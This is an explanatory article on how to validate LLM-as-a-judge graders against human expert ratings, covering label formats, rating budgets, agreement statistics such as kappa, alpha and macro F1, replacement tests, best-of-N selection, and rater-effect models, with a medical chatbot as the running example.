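When the five doctors must each choose one label for the reply, they vote 3–2 for "safe". When they can accept both labels, four accept "safe" and three accept "unsafe". If the company wants to withhold any reply that at least half of its doctors could reasonably call unsafe, it should withhold this one. Judge A labels the reply safe and Judge B labels it unsafe, so A matches the majority label although B makes the decision the company wants. If the company has many replies like this one, validating the judges against the majority label will lead it to choose A.

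Publishing the full 3–2 vote would not solve the problem. If Doctor 3 accepted only "safe" and Doctor 4 only "unsafe", the vote would be the same, but only two doctors would accept "unsafe", and A would be right. An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, expresses this as an equation:

O = F(Eθ)

Here θ is the distribution of response sets that raters would give if they read carefully, E describes their errors, F describes how they pick one label from a set, and O is the distribution of forced-choice votes. Even if nobody makes an error, an evaluator cannot recover θ from O unless the task has an option for every possible response set. For the aspirin reply, a third option, "either label is reasonable", would be enough. In the researchers' simulations, one rating per item with such options was as useful for selecting a judge as three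 ratings per item without them.

Guerdan and colleagues found that, across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial language models, judges selected using forced-choice validation performed up to 31% worse than those selected using response sets.

A case study in the earlier version illustrates why an evaluator who collects response sets still needs a measure of agreement that fits the decision the judge will make. The researchers used judges to decide which online comments to block as toxic. The existing data contained only forced choices, so they had to assume what share of the raters who had not chosen "toxic" would also have accepted that label. When they assumed 30%, agreement with the majority ranked Claude Sonnet 3.5 first, but it matched the human decisions on 55% of comments, while Mistral Small would have matched 84%. When they assumed zero, Claude was the best judge, at 61%, but mean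 squared error, one of the measures that compare response sets, ranked Mistral Small first, even though it matched only 6%.

### Dividing a labelling budget

A company that can afford 1,000 ratings could have one doctor rate each of 1,000 replies or 20 doctors rate each of 50 replies. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology, examines how to choose the number of items (N) and the number of responses per item (K) when the total budget, N × K, is fixed.

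They built a simulator that generates responses from human raters and two models. For each item it draws a distribution of human opinion, for example 90% "toxic" and 10% "not toxic". The human responses and those of Model A come from this distribution, so A imitates the raters perfectly. The distribution for Model B also contains random noise:

B's distribution = (1 − ε) × human distribution + ε × noise

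If ε is 0.3 and 20% of the noise is "toxic", B answers "toxic" 69% of the time (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2). The researchers made B worse than A to test which evaluations would detect the difference. They repeated each simulation 1,000 times and compared the results with a version in which A and B did not differ, looking for budgets that gave a p-value of 0.05 or less. They tried budgets from 100 to 50,000 ratings and up to 500 responses per item.

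To make the opinions realistic, they fitted the simulator to five datasets:

- Toxicity has 107,620 social media comments and 17,280 raters.
- DICES has 350 chatbot conversations that 123 raters assessed for safety.
- D3code has 4,554 items that 4,309 raters from 21 countries assessed for offensiveness.
- JobsQ1 and JobsQ3 are two questions about the same 2,000 tweets on employment, with five raters per tweet.

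The best split depended mainly on the metric. Accuracy compares only the most common response to each item. Total variation, as the paper defines it, adds up the differences between two distributions of responses. This table gives the smallest budget needed to detect the difference with ε at 0.3, and the K that gave the lowest p-value at that budget.

| Dataset | Accuracy: budget | Accuracy: best K | Total variation: budget | Total variation: best K |
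|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| DICES | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| D3code | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| JobsQ1 | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| JobsQ3 | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

In the toxic comment example, A answers "toxic" 90% of the time and B 69%. With one response per item, accuracy over many items separates them. With 100 responses per item, the most common answer from both models is almost certainly "toxic", so accuracy no longer reflects B's noise. Total variation still does, because 90% and 69% differ, but estimating those percentages takes many responses to the same item.

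Pandita and colleagues also tested a metric that counts the items on which each model is closer to the human distribution, and one based on KL divergence, another measure of the difference between distributions. For most datasets, these also did best with more than ten responses per item. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, conclude that practitioners often need more than ten raters per item, rather than the usual one, three or five. This advice is reasonable for an evaluator who wants to know whether a judge reproduces the range of human opinion, but the results mostly favour more items when the evaluator checks a judge against majority labels.

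The values of K in the table are not recommendations for a real benchmark. A budget of 1,000 with 120 responses per item covers only eight comments, and the best result for JobsQ3 comes from a single tweet. So few items can be enough in a simulation where B has the same kind of flaw on every item, but eight comments cannot represent everything that people might call toxic. Using fewer raters per item also gave narrower confidence intervals for total variation. The intervals were narrowest with one to eight responses per item and widened at higher K, even as the measured difference between the models grew.

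The simulations for the two Jobs questions are the least convincing. They extrapolate from five raters per tweet to hundreds, and the distribution fitted to JobsQ1 makes nearly all tweets alike, with about 71% of responses in the same category. Pandita and colleagues acknowledge that they did not collect new ratings to test their recommendations.

Other results are mixed. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) used a similar simulation on seven datasets and found that up to 100 responses per item could make results more reproducible at a fixed budget. But *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating many documents once each ranked systems more stably than rating half as many twice each. That study provides little evidence about using ten or more raters per item. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation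 through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) also models differences between individual raters. This requires knowing which ratings came from the same person, but public benchmarks often omit that information.

For the medical chatbot, a sensible compromise might be to have one or two doctors rate most replies and ten or more rate a random sample. The sample would show how much the doctors disagree, and the company would still cover many kinds of question.

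### Is human agreement a ceiling?

Borgohain and Mariathas write that physician disagreement sets a "structural ceiling" on performance. In HealthBench, the model used as the grader agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other, with both rates between 55% and 75%. These findings don't rule out a better grader, because agreement with human labels is different from accuracy against the true label. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) makes this distinction and points out that many benchmarks confuse the two.

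Suppose every reply really is either safe or unsafe, and each doctor is right 80% of the time, with independent errors. Two doctors will agree on 68% of replies, because both are right on 64% and both are wrong on 4%. A perfect judge will agree with each doctor on 80%. A judge's accuracy, and even its agreement with a doctor, can therefore exceed the agreement between doctors.

However, 80% agreement with one doctor does not establish how accurate a judge is, because the doctor also makes mistakes. If she labels 80 of 100 replies correctly, two judges could each agree with her on 80 replies. One could correct her 20 mistakes and label all 100 replies correctly. The other could repeat her mistakes and mislabel 20 replies that she got right, leaving only 60 correct.

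A grader can outperform a single rater when the construct has a correct answer and the grader makes fewer mistakes, for instance because it learned from many raters whose errors cancelled out. To show this, the evaluator needs a more accurate standard than that rater. Sometimes the truth is known in advance, as with the answers that Zhu assembled from prepared sentences. Otherwise, the evaluator can compare the grader and one doctor with the majority vote of five other doctors. If each doctor is right 80% of the time and all errors, including the grader's, are independent, the majority is right 94% of the time. A grader with 90% accuracy would then agree with the majority on about 85% of replies, while the single doctor would agree with it on about 77%. If the grader shares the panel's misconceptions, this comparison will make it look more accurate than it is.

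The ceiling argument is partly right when several judgments are legitimate. If doctors split 60 to 40 over a reply and neither side is mistaken, no single verdict can match a randomly chosen doctor more than 60% of the time. Two randomly chosen doctors would agree only 52% of the time, so a judge that always gave the majority's answer would agree with doctors more often than they agree with one another. This would make it good at predicting doctors' opinions, but it wouldn't be evidence that its medical judgment is better than theirs.

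For factual questions, the company could ask specialists to check replies against the medical literature, without knowing which verdict came from the judge and which from a doctor. They should review a sample of the agreements as well as the disagreements, or they will miss errors that the judge and the doctor share.

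## Measuring a grader's agreement with human experts

Suppose the company wants to measure how closely its judge agrees with its doctors on 100 of the chatbot's answers. The doctors pass 80 of the answers and the judge passes 90.

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors pass | 75 | 5 | 80 |
| Doctors fail | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Percentage agreement is the share of answers that get the same verdict from the judge and the doctors, which here is 80%. A judge that passed every answer without reading it would also agree with the doctors on 80%. Percentage agreement does not correct for agreement expected by chance, which is high when most answers deserve the same verdict.

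Cohen's kappa corrects for this. *Meta-Evaluation of Translation Evaluation Methods* (2016) describes it as the proportion of agreement left after removing what chance would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if the doctors and the judge kept their overall pass rates but gave their verdicts independently. They would then both pass an answer 72% of the time (0.8 × 0.9) and both fail it 2% of the time (0.2 × 0.1), so chance agreement is 74%. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74), or about 0.23, compared with zero for the judge that passes everything.

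The same percentage agreement can give a much higher kappa when chance agreement is lower. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical uses of LLM judges, includes a study with 80% agreement and a kappa of 0.59, which implies chance agreement of about 51%.

Kappa does not reflect the direction of the errors. The judge passes 15 of the 20 answers that the doctors failed. If the doctors and the judge swapped places in the table, kappa would still be 0.23, but the judge would be rejecting 15 answers that the doctors passed. For a medical chatbot, passing bad answers is much worse than rejecting good ones.

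Kappa also depends on how common each verdict is. A judge that labels 90% of good answers and 90% of bad answers correctly has a kappa of 0.80 if half of the answers are good, but only 0.43 if 95% are. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a paper on extracting legal reasoning from court decisions, ratings of the form of summaries had a kappa of −0.11 even though 78.6% matched exactly and none differed by more than one point. Nearly all the ratings were in one category, so kappa depended on a handful of exceptions. An evaluator who reports kappa should therefore also publish the table of counts.

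### Scores on a scale

For scores from 1 to 10, ordinary kappa treats a 9 against an 8 as no better than a 9 against a 1. Weighted kappa gives each disagreement a penalty that grows with its size:

weighted κ = 1 − (average penalty observed) / (average penalty expected by chance)

With quadratic weights, the penalty is the square of the difference between the two scores. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) uses this version for a score with ordered levels and compares the judge's kappa with the ten kappas from pairing five experts with each other. Weighted kappa doesn't distinguish a few large errors from many small ones, because one three-point disagreement adds the same penalty as nine one-point disagreements. The penalty also doesn't depend on the pass mark, so scoring a reply 8 instead of 7 adds one point whether or not it makes the reply pass.

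Krippendorff's alpha has the same form, one minus observed disagreement over expected disagreement, but it calculates expected disagreement from all the raters' pooled labels. In the opening example it is 0.22, almost the same as kappa. Alpha accepts any number of raters, several kinds of scale and missing ratings, which is useful because doctors on a large panel seldom all rate every answer. However, it doesn't identify who disagreed. If a judge joins a panel of four doctors, only four of the ten pairs of raters include the judge, so good agreement among the doctors can keep alpha high despite the judge's mistakes.

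Rank correlation compares the order of two sets of scores. Spearman's version is the ordinary correlation between the ranks, and Kendall's tau is the share of pairs that both raters put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Both ignore how high the scores are. If doctors give four chatbots average scores of 5, 6, 7 and 8, and a judge gives them 7, 8, 9 and 10, the rank correlation is a perfect 1, but with a pass mark of 8, the doctors would approve one chatbot and the judge would approve three.

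Ordinary (Pearson) correlation also misses a constant difference in strictness. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, therefore also reports the mean absolute error, the average size of the gap between the judge's score and the human one. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), 36 of the 54 judges had a correlation of at least 0.80 with human scores, but nine of those 36 then failed a comparison based on kappa.

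### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

The largest comparison of these statistics comes from Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*. They tested 21 judges from nine providers and collected about 541,000 judgments in March and April 2026. They used three benchmarks:

- MT-bench, with 2,391 comparisons in which experts had picked the better answer or declared a tie;
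- JudgeBench, with 350 comparisons labelled for objective correctness;
- RewardBench, with 2,981 pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer.

The researchers first collected one verdict per item and compared it with the human label. They then had most of the judges repeat the MT-bench and JudgeBench comparisons three to five times, with the answers in both orders, and ran a separate check for bias on MT-bench. They set every model's temperature to zero to reduce random variation. They also turned off or minimised reasoning, so the same models might do better with it on.

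| Judge | MT-bench: raw agreement | MT-bench: kappa | JudgeBench: kappa | RewardBench: kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 0.511 | 0.841 | 0.898 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 0.489 | 0.875 | 0.879 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 0.465 | 0.283 | 0.769 |
| Minimax M2.7 | 82.8% | 0.430 | 0.715 | 0.834 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 81.0% | 0.406 | 0.289 | 0.616 |

On MT-bench, kappa was between 33.8 and 41.3 points below raw agreement for every judge. The average gap was 38.6 points, compared with about 24 on JudgeBench and 10 on RewardBench. Chance agreement, which Norman and colleagues give as the cause, can explain only part of the MT-bench gap. They excluded comparisons that the experts called ties when they calculated raw agreement, but apparently included them when they calculated kappa. If chance agreement is about one third, as they estimate, Gemini 3.1 Pro's raw agreement of 84.9%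 would give a kappa of 0.77, but they found 0.511. That kappa corresponds to about 67% agreement, so roughly half of the gap probably comes from ties. Excluding ties still makes a judge look better than it is, but the remedy is to report its performance on them rather than to correct for chance.

Kappa depends on the distribution of the correct labels, and RewardBench is an extreme case. The standard software for running generative judges on it always puts the preferred answer first, so the correct verdict is always "A". Observed agreement then equals chance agreement, and even a very accurate judge has a kappa of zero. Norman and colleagues had to randomise the order of the answers to get a meaningful kappa.

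The judges' ranks also changed between benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 5th on MT-bench to 20th on JudgeBench, a drop of 15 places (the paper's abstract gives the largest shift as 14), while Minimax M2.7 rose from 17th to 5th. Many of the rank differences on MT-bench may be noise, because all 21 judges have kappas between 0.376 and 0.511 and the paper gives no confidence intervals. Kappas on JudgeBench range much more widely, from 0.271 to 0.875, and Llama's poor result there is hard to dismiss as noise. The benchmarks also measure different constructs, so a judge that is good at predicting which answer people will like, as MT-bench requires, can still be bad at recognising which answer is correct, as JudgeBench requires.

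Two judges were highly repeatable but strongly biased towards answers in a particular position. Over repeated runs on MT-bench, Qwen 3 8B had an alpha of 0.992 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had 0.988. Their position bias scores, where zero means no preference, were 0.192 and 0.125, the worst of the 21 judges. When the researchers swapped the order of the answers, Qwen changed its verdict on 19% of MT-bench pairs and 37% of JudgeBench pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a bias of only 0.002 despite being in the same family as Flash, so related models don't necessarily share a bias. Length was a smaller problem, at least with the one prompt the researchers used. No judge's verdicts correlated with the difference in length by more than 0.011.

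Norman and colleagues say that anyone deploying a judge should report a chance-corrected statistic, swap the answers' positions, repeat the grading at least three times, and test on both a preference benchmark and a correctness benchmark. Swapping positions is a sensible first step because it needs no human labels.

### Comparing the grader with a second expert

A kappa of 0.5 between a grader and doctors is poor if doctors reach 0.8 with one another, but respectable if they reach only 0.5. Evaluators therefore need a human baseline, the same statistic calculated between experts on the same answers. Published checks exist for the graders of several well-known benchmarks, but the baselines vary in quality.

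HealthBench uses macro F1 to measure how well the grader and a physician agree on whether a reply meets a criterion. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, also uses it. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", so the rarer verdict counts as much as the more common one. F1 for a verdict is twice the number of cases where both raters gave it, divided by the sum of the times each rater gave it. In the opening example, F1 is 150/170 (0.88) for passes and 10/30 (0.33) for fails, so macro F1 is 0.61, compared with 0.44 for the judge that passes everything.

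According to Borgohain and Mariathas, HealthBench's GPT-4.1 grader had a macro F1 of 0.709, while physicians' agreement with one another ranged from 0.57 to 0.73 depending on the theme of the conversation. The grader's overall score is within the human range, but the grader may not match physicians on every theme. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of the benchmark, also tested graders on 52 of HealthBench's cases. Their agreement with physicians was between 0.667 and 0.674, compared with 0.728 among the physicians themselves. The sample is small, but it suggests that the graders were slightly worse than a second physician.

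The Japanese data also show that the choice of baseline can change the conclusion. Two physicians judged each case, and reviewers settled their disagreements to produce gold labels. The physicians' macro F1 was 0.756 against each other but 0.858 and 0.898 against the gold labels. The higher figures are inflated because the physicians' own verdicts went into the gold labels. But 0.756 may be too low a baseline for a grader checked against the gold labels, since adjudication should have removed some of the individual mistakes that lowered the physicians' agreement with each other. A third physician who had no part in the labelling would be a fairer comparison.

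*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) presents a set of work tasks from 44 occupations, graded mainly by people. The researchers, from OpenAI, asked professionals to compare pieces of work without knowing who or what had produced them. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. The researchers also trained an experimental grader to imitate these experts on a public subset of 220 tasks. It agreed with them 66% of the time, compared with 71% for the experts with one another. If the comparisons had two equally common outcomes, these rates would correspond to kappas of about 0.32 and 0.42, so correcting for chance agreement would double the five-point gap. The researchers do not consider the grader a full substitute for experts, and they don't offer automated grading for every task in the subset.

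PaperBench tests whether AI systems can replicate AI research. Its rubrics break each paper into many small requirements, and a judge decides whether the replication meets each one. *PaperBench* (2025) checks this judge against human grades on partial replications of five papers. It compares five OpenAI models and selects o3-mini, which had an F1 of 0.83 and cost $66 per paper, as the most cost-effective. The check closely matches the judge's actual job, but five papers cannot represent all of AI research. We also cannot treat 0.83 as human-level performance without a comparable score for a second person grading the same replications.

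An average agreement rate can hide large differences between criteria. Suppose a judge agrees with doctors 95% of the time on whether a reply names a safer medicine, but only 65% of the time on whether it explains when to see a doctor. The average is 80%. A company that saw the separate figures could use the judge for the first criterion and keep doctors for the second.

### The alternative annotator test

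Even with a human baseline, the evaluator must decide whether the grader is close enough to it. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a statistical test for making this decision. It requires at least three human annotators and usually 50 to 100 items that they and the grader have all labelled.

Suppose three doctors and the judge label 100 replies. The evaluator sets Doctor 1 aside and checks, for each reply, whether the judge or Doctor 1 agrees with more of the other two doctors. They tie on 70 replies, Doctor 1 does better on 18, and the judge does better on 12. Ties count for both, so the judge does at least as well as Doctor 1 on 82% of replies, and Doctor 1 does at least as well as the judge on 88%.

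The judge does not have to beat the doctor outright. It has to exceed the doctor's figure minus a margin, ε, which reflects how much cheaper the judge is:

judge's share > doctor's share − ε

With ε at 0.2, the judge must score above 68%. A paired t-test on the 100 replies gives a p-value of about 0.006, so the judge passes. With ε at 0.1, it must score above 78%, and the p-value of 0.23 is too high to conclude that it does. The evaluator repeats the procedure with Doctor 2 and Doctor 3, corrects the p-values for the number of tests, and accepts the judge as a replacement for human annotators if it passes against at least half of them.

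Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets. On nine, at least one model passed with some form of prompt. None passed on SummEval with a plain prompt, but two did after the researchers added four labelled examples. On skin lesion images, the models passed for colour features but struggled with shape. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the pass rates are less useful now than the finding that success varies within a single task.

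The margin is the most debatable part of the test. Calderon and colleagues set ε at 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts, because experts cost more. The test is therefore most lenient when the judge replaces an expert, where mistakes often do the most harm. A company assessing medical advice should choose a smaller margin or require the judge to win against more than half of the doctors. Calderon and colleagues also prove that, for categorical labels, the best possible judge under their method always gives the majority's answer, so the test rewards conformity and passing it does not show whether a judge takes account of legitimate minority views.

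*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) relaxes its predecessor's requirement that the same people label every item. It takes three human labels for each item, replaces one at random with the judge's label, and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after. It repeats this on many resampled sets of items. By default, disagreement (1 − alpha) may grow by no more than 10%, so if alpha is 0.80 with only human labels, it may fall to 0.78 with the judge's labels included.

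Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Judges passed the test in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, and in 95 when each used its best prompt. Every judge passed the test on one dataset of restaurant reviews, and none passed it on a dataset about loneliness where the human alpha was 0.90. One dataset of images had independent correct labels, which the researchers used to check the test itself. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the human annotators passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

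The test is less informative when the human raters barely agree. In simulations, a judge that gave random labels started to pass once the human alpha fell below 0.1, because there was little agreement left for it to reduce. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. That is still low for doctors' safety labels, and a company with an alpha of 0.2 should probably rewrite its criteria before testing a judge.

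### Choosing the best of several answers

Many systems generate several answers to a question and use a judge to pick one. A judge can pick badly even when its scores agree well with human scores overall. Suppose doctors score two answers to an easy question 9 and 8, and two answers to a difficult question 3 and 2. A judge scores the same answers 8 and 9 for the easy question, and 2 and 3 for the difficult one. The correlation is 0.95, but the judge picks the worse answer both times. The correlation is high because the doctors and the judge both give higher scores on the easy question, which doesn't help in choosing between answers to the same question.

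Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, found this problem on 5,000 questions from Chatbot Arena, each with four candidate answers. GPT-5 scored each answer from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared its choices with existing reference scores. He measured their value by recovery:

recovery = (judge's choice − random choice) / (best choice − random choice)

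Each term is the average reference score of the chosen answers. If random choice averages 5.0, perfect choice averages 7.0 and the judge's choices average 5.4, recovery is 20%.

The judge's overall correlation with the reference scores was 0.47, but its recovery was only 21.0%. It picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing. After Landesberg subtracted each question's average score from the scores of its answers, the correlation fell to 0.27. Differences between questions accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores, so the overall correlation mostly measured agreement about those differences. The judge also used only about 20 different scores and tied two-thirds of the pairs of answers to the same question.

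Asking the judge to compare two answers directly helped with the ties. On 7,000 pairs, recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%, though 500 of these pairs were easy because they included a deliberately bad answer. The improvement didn't hold in a stricter test with four answers and a fixed budget, where comparing every pair did worse than scoring each answer separately. Recalibrating the scores with a transformation that preserved their order improved the overall correlation by about 23% on average across five judges, but it left recovery almost unchanged because the same answers still ranked highest.

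Stronger judges can do much better. On a sample of 500 questions, GPT-5.2's correlation with the reference scores was 0.87 overall and 0.70 within questions, and its recovery was 69.4%. All five judges that Landesberg compared did worse within questions than overall. The reference scores are a proxy for quality, so the exact percentages may not apply to expert medical judgments. The difference between the two correlations would matter for any reference, though.

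The candidate answers in the test also need to be as similar to one another as those in real use. When Landesberg added the deliberately bad answers to the main comparison, GPT-5's overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and its recovery from 21% to 67%, even though it was no better at distinguishing plausible answers.

### Matching the statistic to the decision

If the company uses the judge to rank chatbots, it should compare each chatbot's average score from the judge with its average from the doctors, using Spearman's correlation or Kendall's tau. It should also report the difference between the two averages for each chatbot, because a judge may be more lenient to blunt chatbots than to cautious ones. The company should be cautious about a high correlation from a few chatbots, because five chatbots form only ten pairs, and reversing one pair lowers tau from 1.0 to 0.8.

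A pass–fail decision depends on agreement at the pass mark. Kappa summarizes this agreement better than percentage agreement or correlation does. BenGER uses it for the pass mark in German legal grading because scores can correlate highly without agreeing on which answers pass. The company in the opening example also needs to know both error rates, which are how often its judge passes answers that the doctors failed and how often it fails answers that they passed. The judge passes 75% of the answers that the doctors failed, which is reason enough not to let it approve medical advice.

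Recovery is the most useful statistic when the judge selects the best of several answers, and the correlation within questions can help explain a poor result. If the chatbot writes four answers to each question and shows parents the one with the highest score, doctors have to rate all four answers to every question in the sample. If they rate only one answer per question, the company can't tell whether the judge would have picked the right one.

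## Severity, halo and drift in graders' scores

Suppose the doctors give one of the chatbot's replies an 8 and the judge gives it a 6. The judge may score every reply lower than the doctors do, which testing specialists call severity. A low mark for the reply's tone may have pulled down its mark for accuracy as well, which is called halo. Or the judge's scores may have matched the doctors' last month and changed when its provider released a new version, which is called drift. These faults need different remedies, and a correlation or a kappa does not show which one is present. Two methods from research on human raters, generalizability theory and many-facet Rasch measurement, can help identify it.

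### Where the variance comes from

Generalizability theory treats a score as one of many that the same response could have received from other graders or on other occasions. Brennan (2003), in *Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory*, traces its essential features to technical reports that Lee Cronbach, Goldine Gleser and N. Rajaratnam wrote in 1960 and 1961. In a G-study, the investigator collects scores under several conditions and estimates how much of their variance comes from responses, graders, occasions and residual noise. A D-study then uses those estimates to predict the reliability of a different design, such as one with more graders.

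Take a simple case in which differences between responses contribute a variance of 4, differences in severity between graders contribute 1, and noise from one call to the next contributes 1. Dependability is the share of the final score's variance that comes from the responses:

dependability = 4 / (4 + 1/g + 1/(g × c))

Here g is the number of graders and c is the number of calls to each.

| Design | Calculation | Dependability |
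|---|---|---|
| One call to one grader | 4 / (4 + 1 + 1) | 0.67 |
| Four calls to one grader | 4 / (4 + 1 + 0.25) | 0.76 |
| One call to each of four graders | 4 / (4 + 0.25 + 0.25) | 0.89 |

The last two designs both use four calls. Repeated calls to one grader average out the noise, but the grader is equally severe in each call, so no number of calls can raise dependability above 4/5, or 0.80. Using four graders also averages out some of the severity.

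Dependability is the right coefficient when the level of the score matters, as it does with a pass mark. If the company only wants to rank replies and one judge marks them all, severity lowers every score equally and leaves the order unchanged. The investigator can then leave severity out of the error and use the generalizability coefficient, which is 4/5 (0.80) for one call and 4/4.25 (0.94) for four calls. Severity does affect the ranking if one judge marks the first chatbot and another marks the second.

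Graders also disagree about particular responses. One judge may reward bullet points more than another does. This interaction between grader and response changes rankings, and more calls to the same grader do not reduce it. Separating it from noise requires each grader to score each response more than once. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026) analyses 24 configurations of a neural essay scorer but has only one score per combination of conditions, so it cannot separate the most complex interaction from pure error.

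Each repeated call must also produce a new judgment. When Anand (2026) first collected repeated judgments for *Ask Which, Not How Good*, 99.8% of the repeats were copies of the first response, because the service relaying the requests had saved and reused it. Those data would have made the judges look perfectly consistent.

Anand applied the theory to whole AI systems instead of single responses. A benchmark's designer can reduce the noise from the choice of questions by adding more questions. But if a judge overrates one system relative to the others, it is likely to do so on the new questions too. With one judge, reliability therefore approaches a ceiling:

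ceiling = V(system) / (V(system) + V(system × judge))

V(system) is the variance between systems, and V(system × judge) is the variance from judges favouring different systems. On MT-bench questions, with six current judges and a generic rubric, Anand estimated a ceiling of 0.798, so a single judge could never reach the customary threshold of 0.8. Adding three more judges, one of them deliberately weak, lowered the estimate to 0.600, so the ceiling depends on which judges the investigator treats as interchangeable. The ceiling also depends on the scoring procedure, and rose to 0.986 when judges compared two answers directly instead of scoring each one.

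Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, show that one judge can be harsh towards one system and lenient towards another. They had five models answer the MT-bench questions and score the answers from 1 to 10. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the answers of Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, an average of 5.99, while Qwen gave its own answers 8.02. But Claude was the more lenient judge of GPT-5.2's answers, with an average of 8.49 against Qwen's 7.91, so no single correction for severity could reconcile the two judges' scores.

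Having all five judges score every answer is expensive, so Zhu and colleagues recommend rotating them, with each judge scoring an equal share. They simulated evaluations with five calls per question and checked how often the top-ranked model differed from the full panel's choice. It differed in 51% of simulations with a single judge and 20% with rotation. Rotation cancels each judge's average deviation from the panel, but it does not correct a bias that the whole panel shares.

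### Many-facet Rasch measurement

Generalizability theory estimates how much graders vary in severity. Many-facet Rasch measurement estimates the severity of each one and adjusts the scores for it. A facet is a condition of measurement that can vary, such as the rater or the criterion. The model, which Linacre published in 1989, predicts how likely a response is to receive one score rather than the score just below it:

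log[P(score k) / P(score k − 1)] = θ − δ − ρ − τₖ

θ is the quality of the response, δ is the difficulty of the criterion, and ρ is the severity of the rater. The threshold τₖ represents how hard it is to move from score k − 1 to score k. All four are on the same scale, in units called logits.

Suppose a reply has a quality of 1.5, the criterion has a difficulty of 0.5, and the threshold between a 3 and a 4 is zero. For a rater of average severity (ρ = 0), the right-hand side is 1.0. If the rater gives the reply a 3 or a 4, the probability of a 4 is 0.73. For a harsher rater with ρ = 1, that probability falls to 0.50.

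Nobody can observe these quantities directly, so software searches for the values that make the recorded scores most probable. Because the formula depends only on differences, the analyst must fix a zero point, for instance by setting the average severity to zero. The raters must also score some of the same replies. If Doctor A averages 6 on one set of replies and Doctor B averages 8 on another, B may be more lenient or may have seen better replies. If both rate 20 of the same replies and B's scores are two points higher on those too, the difference is probably due to severity. Because the estimates of θ account for who rated each reply, a reply that got a 6 from two harsh doctors ends up with a higher θ than one that got a 6 from two lenient doctors.

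Two raters can disagree often and still both be useful. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) argues that raters need not give the same answers if each interprets the questions consistently. In *Examining Rater Effects in TestDaF Writing and Speaking Performance Assessments*, Eckes found that raters of a German language exam differed strongly in severity but were fairly consistent in their overall ratings, a pattern that suits the faceted Rasch model well.

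The standard model is less suitable when severity changes. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) points out that analysts usually assume a rater is equally severe towards everyone and that the order of the ratings does not matter. The first assumption did not hold for Claude and Qwen on MT-bench. More flexible models exist, but *Rating the Raters* (2026) explains that the Rasch tradition requires the data to fit the model, so a poor fit is a reason to examine the ratings before changing the model.

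### Adjusting human labels

*Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) used the model to adjust human ratings from an OpenAI study of news summaries. Fifteen trained raters had scored summaries from 19 sources for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality, each from 1 to 7. The sources included many AI systems, human writers, and a baseline that copied the article's first three sentences.

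Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish let each rater have their own thresholds so they could estimate centrality, the tendency to favor the middle of the scale. If a rater's thresholds are far apart, a summary has to be very good to get a 7 and very bad to get a 1, so most summaries get scores in between. Rater 10 showed this tendency and was also severe.

T5 had the highest raw average of the AI systems, and the best of the models that OpenAI trained on human feedback came third. After the adjustment for rater severity, two of the human-feedback models ranked above everything else, including the human-written summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that the raw scores misrepresented the systems because some systems had harsher raters than others.

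This new ranking is weak evidence about which system was best. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on, so a harsh rater should have lowered every system's average by a similar amount, unless they were harsher on some systems than others. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish also fitted the model separately for each system, because a version that included the system as a facet could not produce estimates. Separate fits do not necessarily share a zero point, so comparing their results is risky. They call the analysis a proof of concept, and it demonstrates well how to find raters like Rater 10.

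### Twelve judges and 2,377 essays

In the August 2026 preprint *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli applied both methods to 12 AI judges from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen, all run on the Amazon Bedrock platform. The judges scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, and 11 also scored 1,400 English essays from ASAP, a public collection for research on automated scoring. Each judge scored each essay at least three times. Sunkavalli wrote down the hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting the data but uploaded them to a public repository only afterwards, so the evidence for that order comes from the author's own records.

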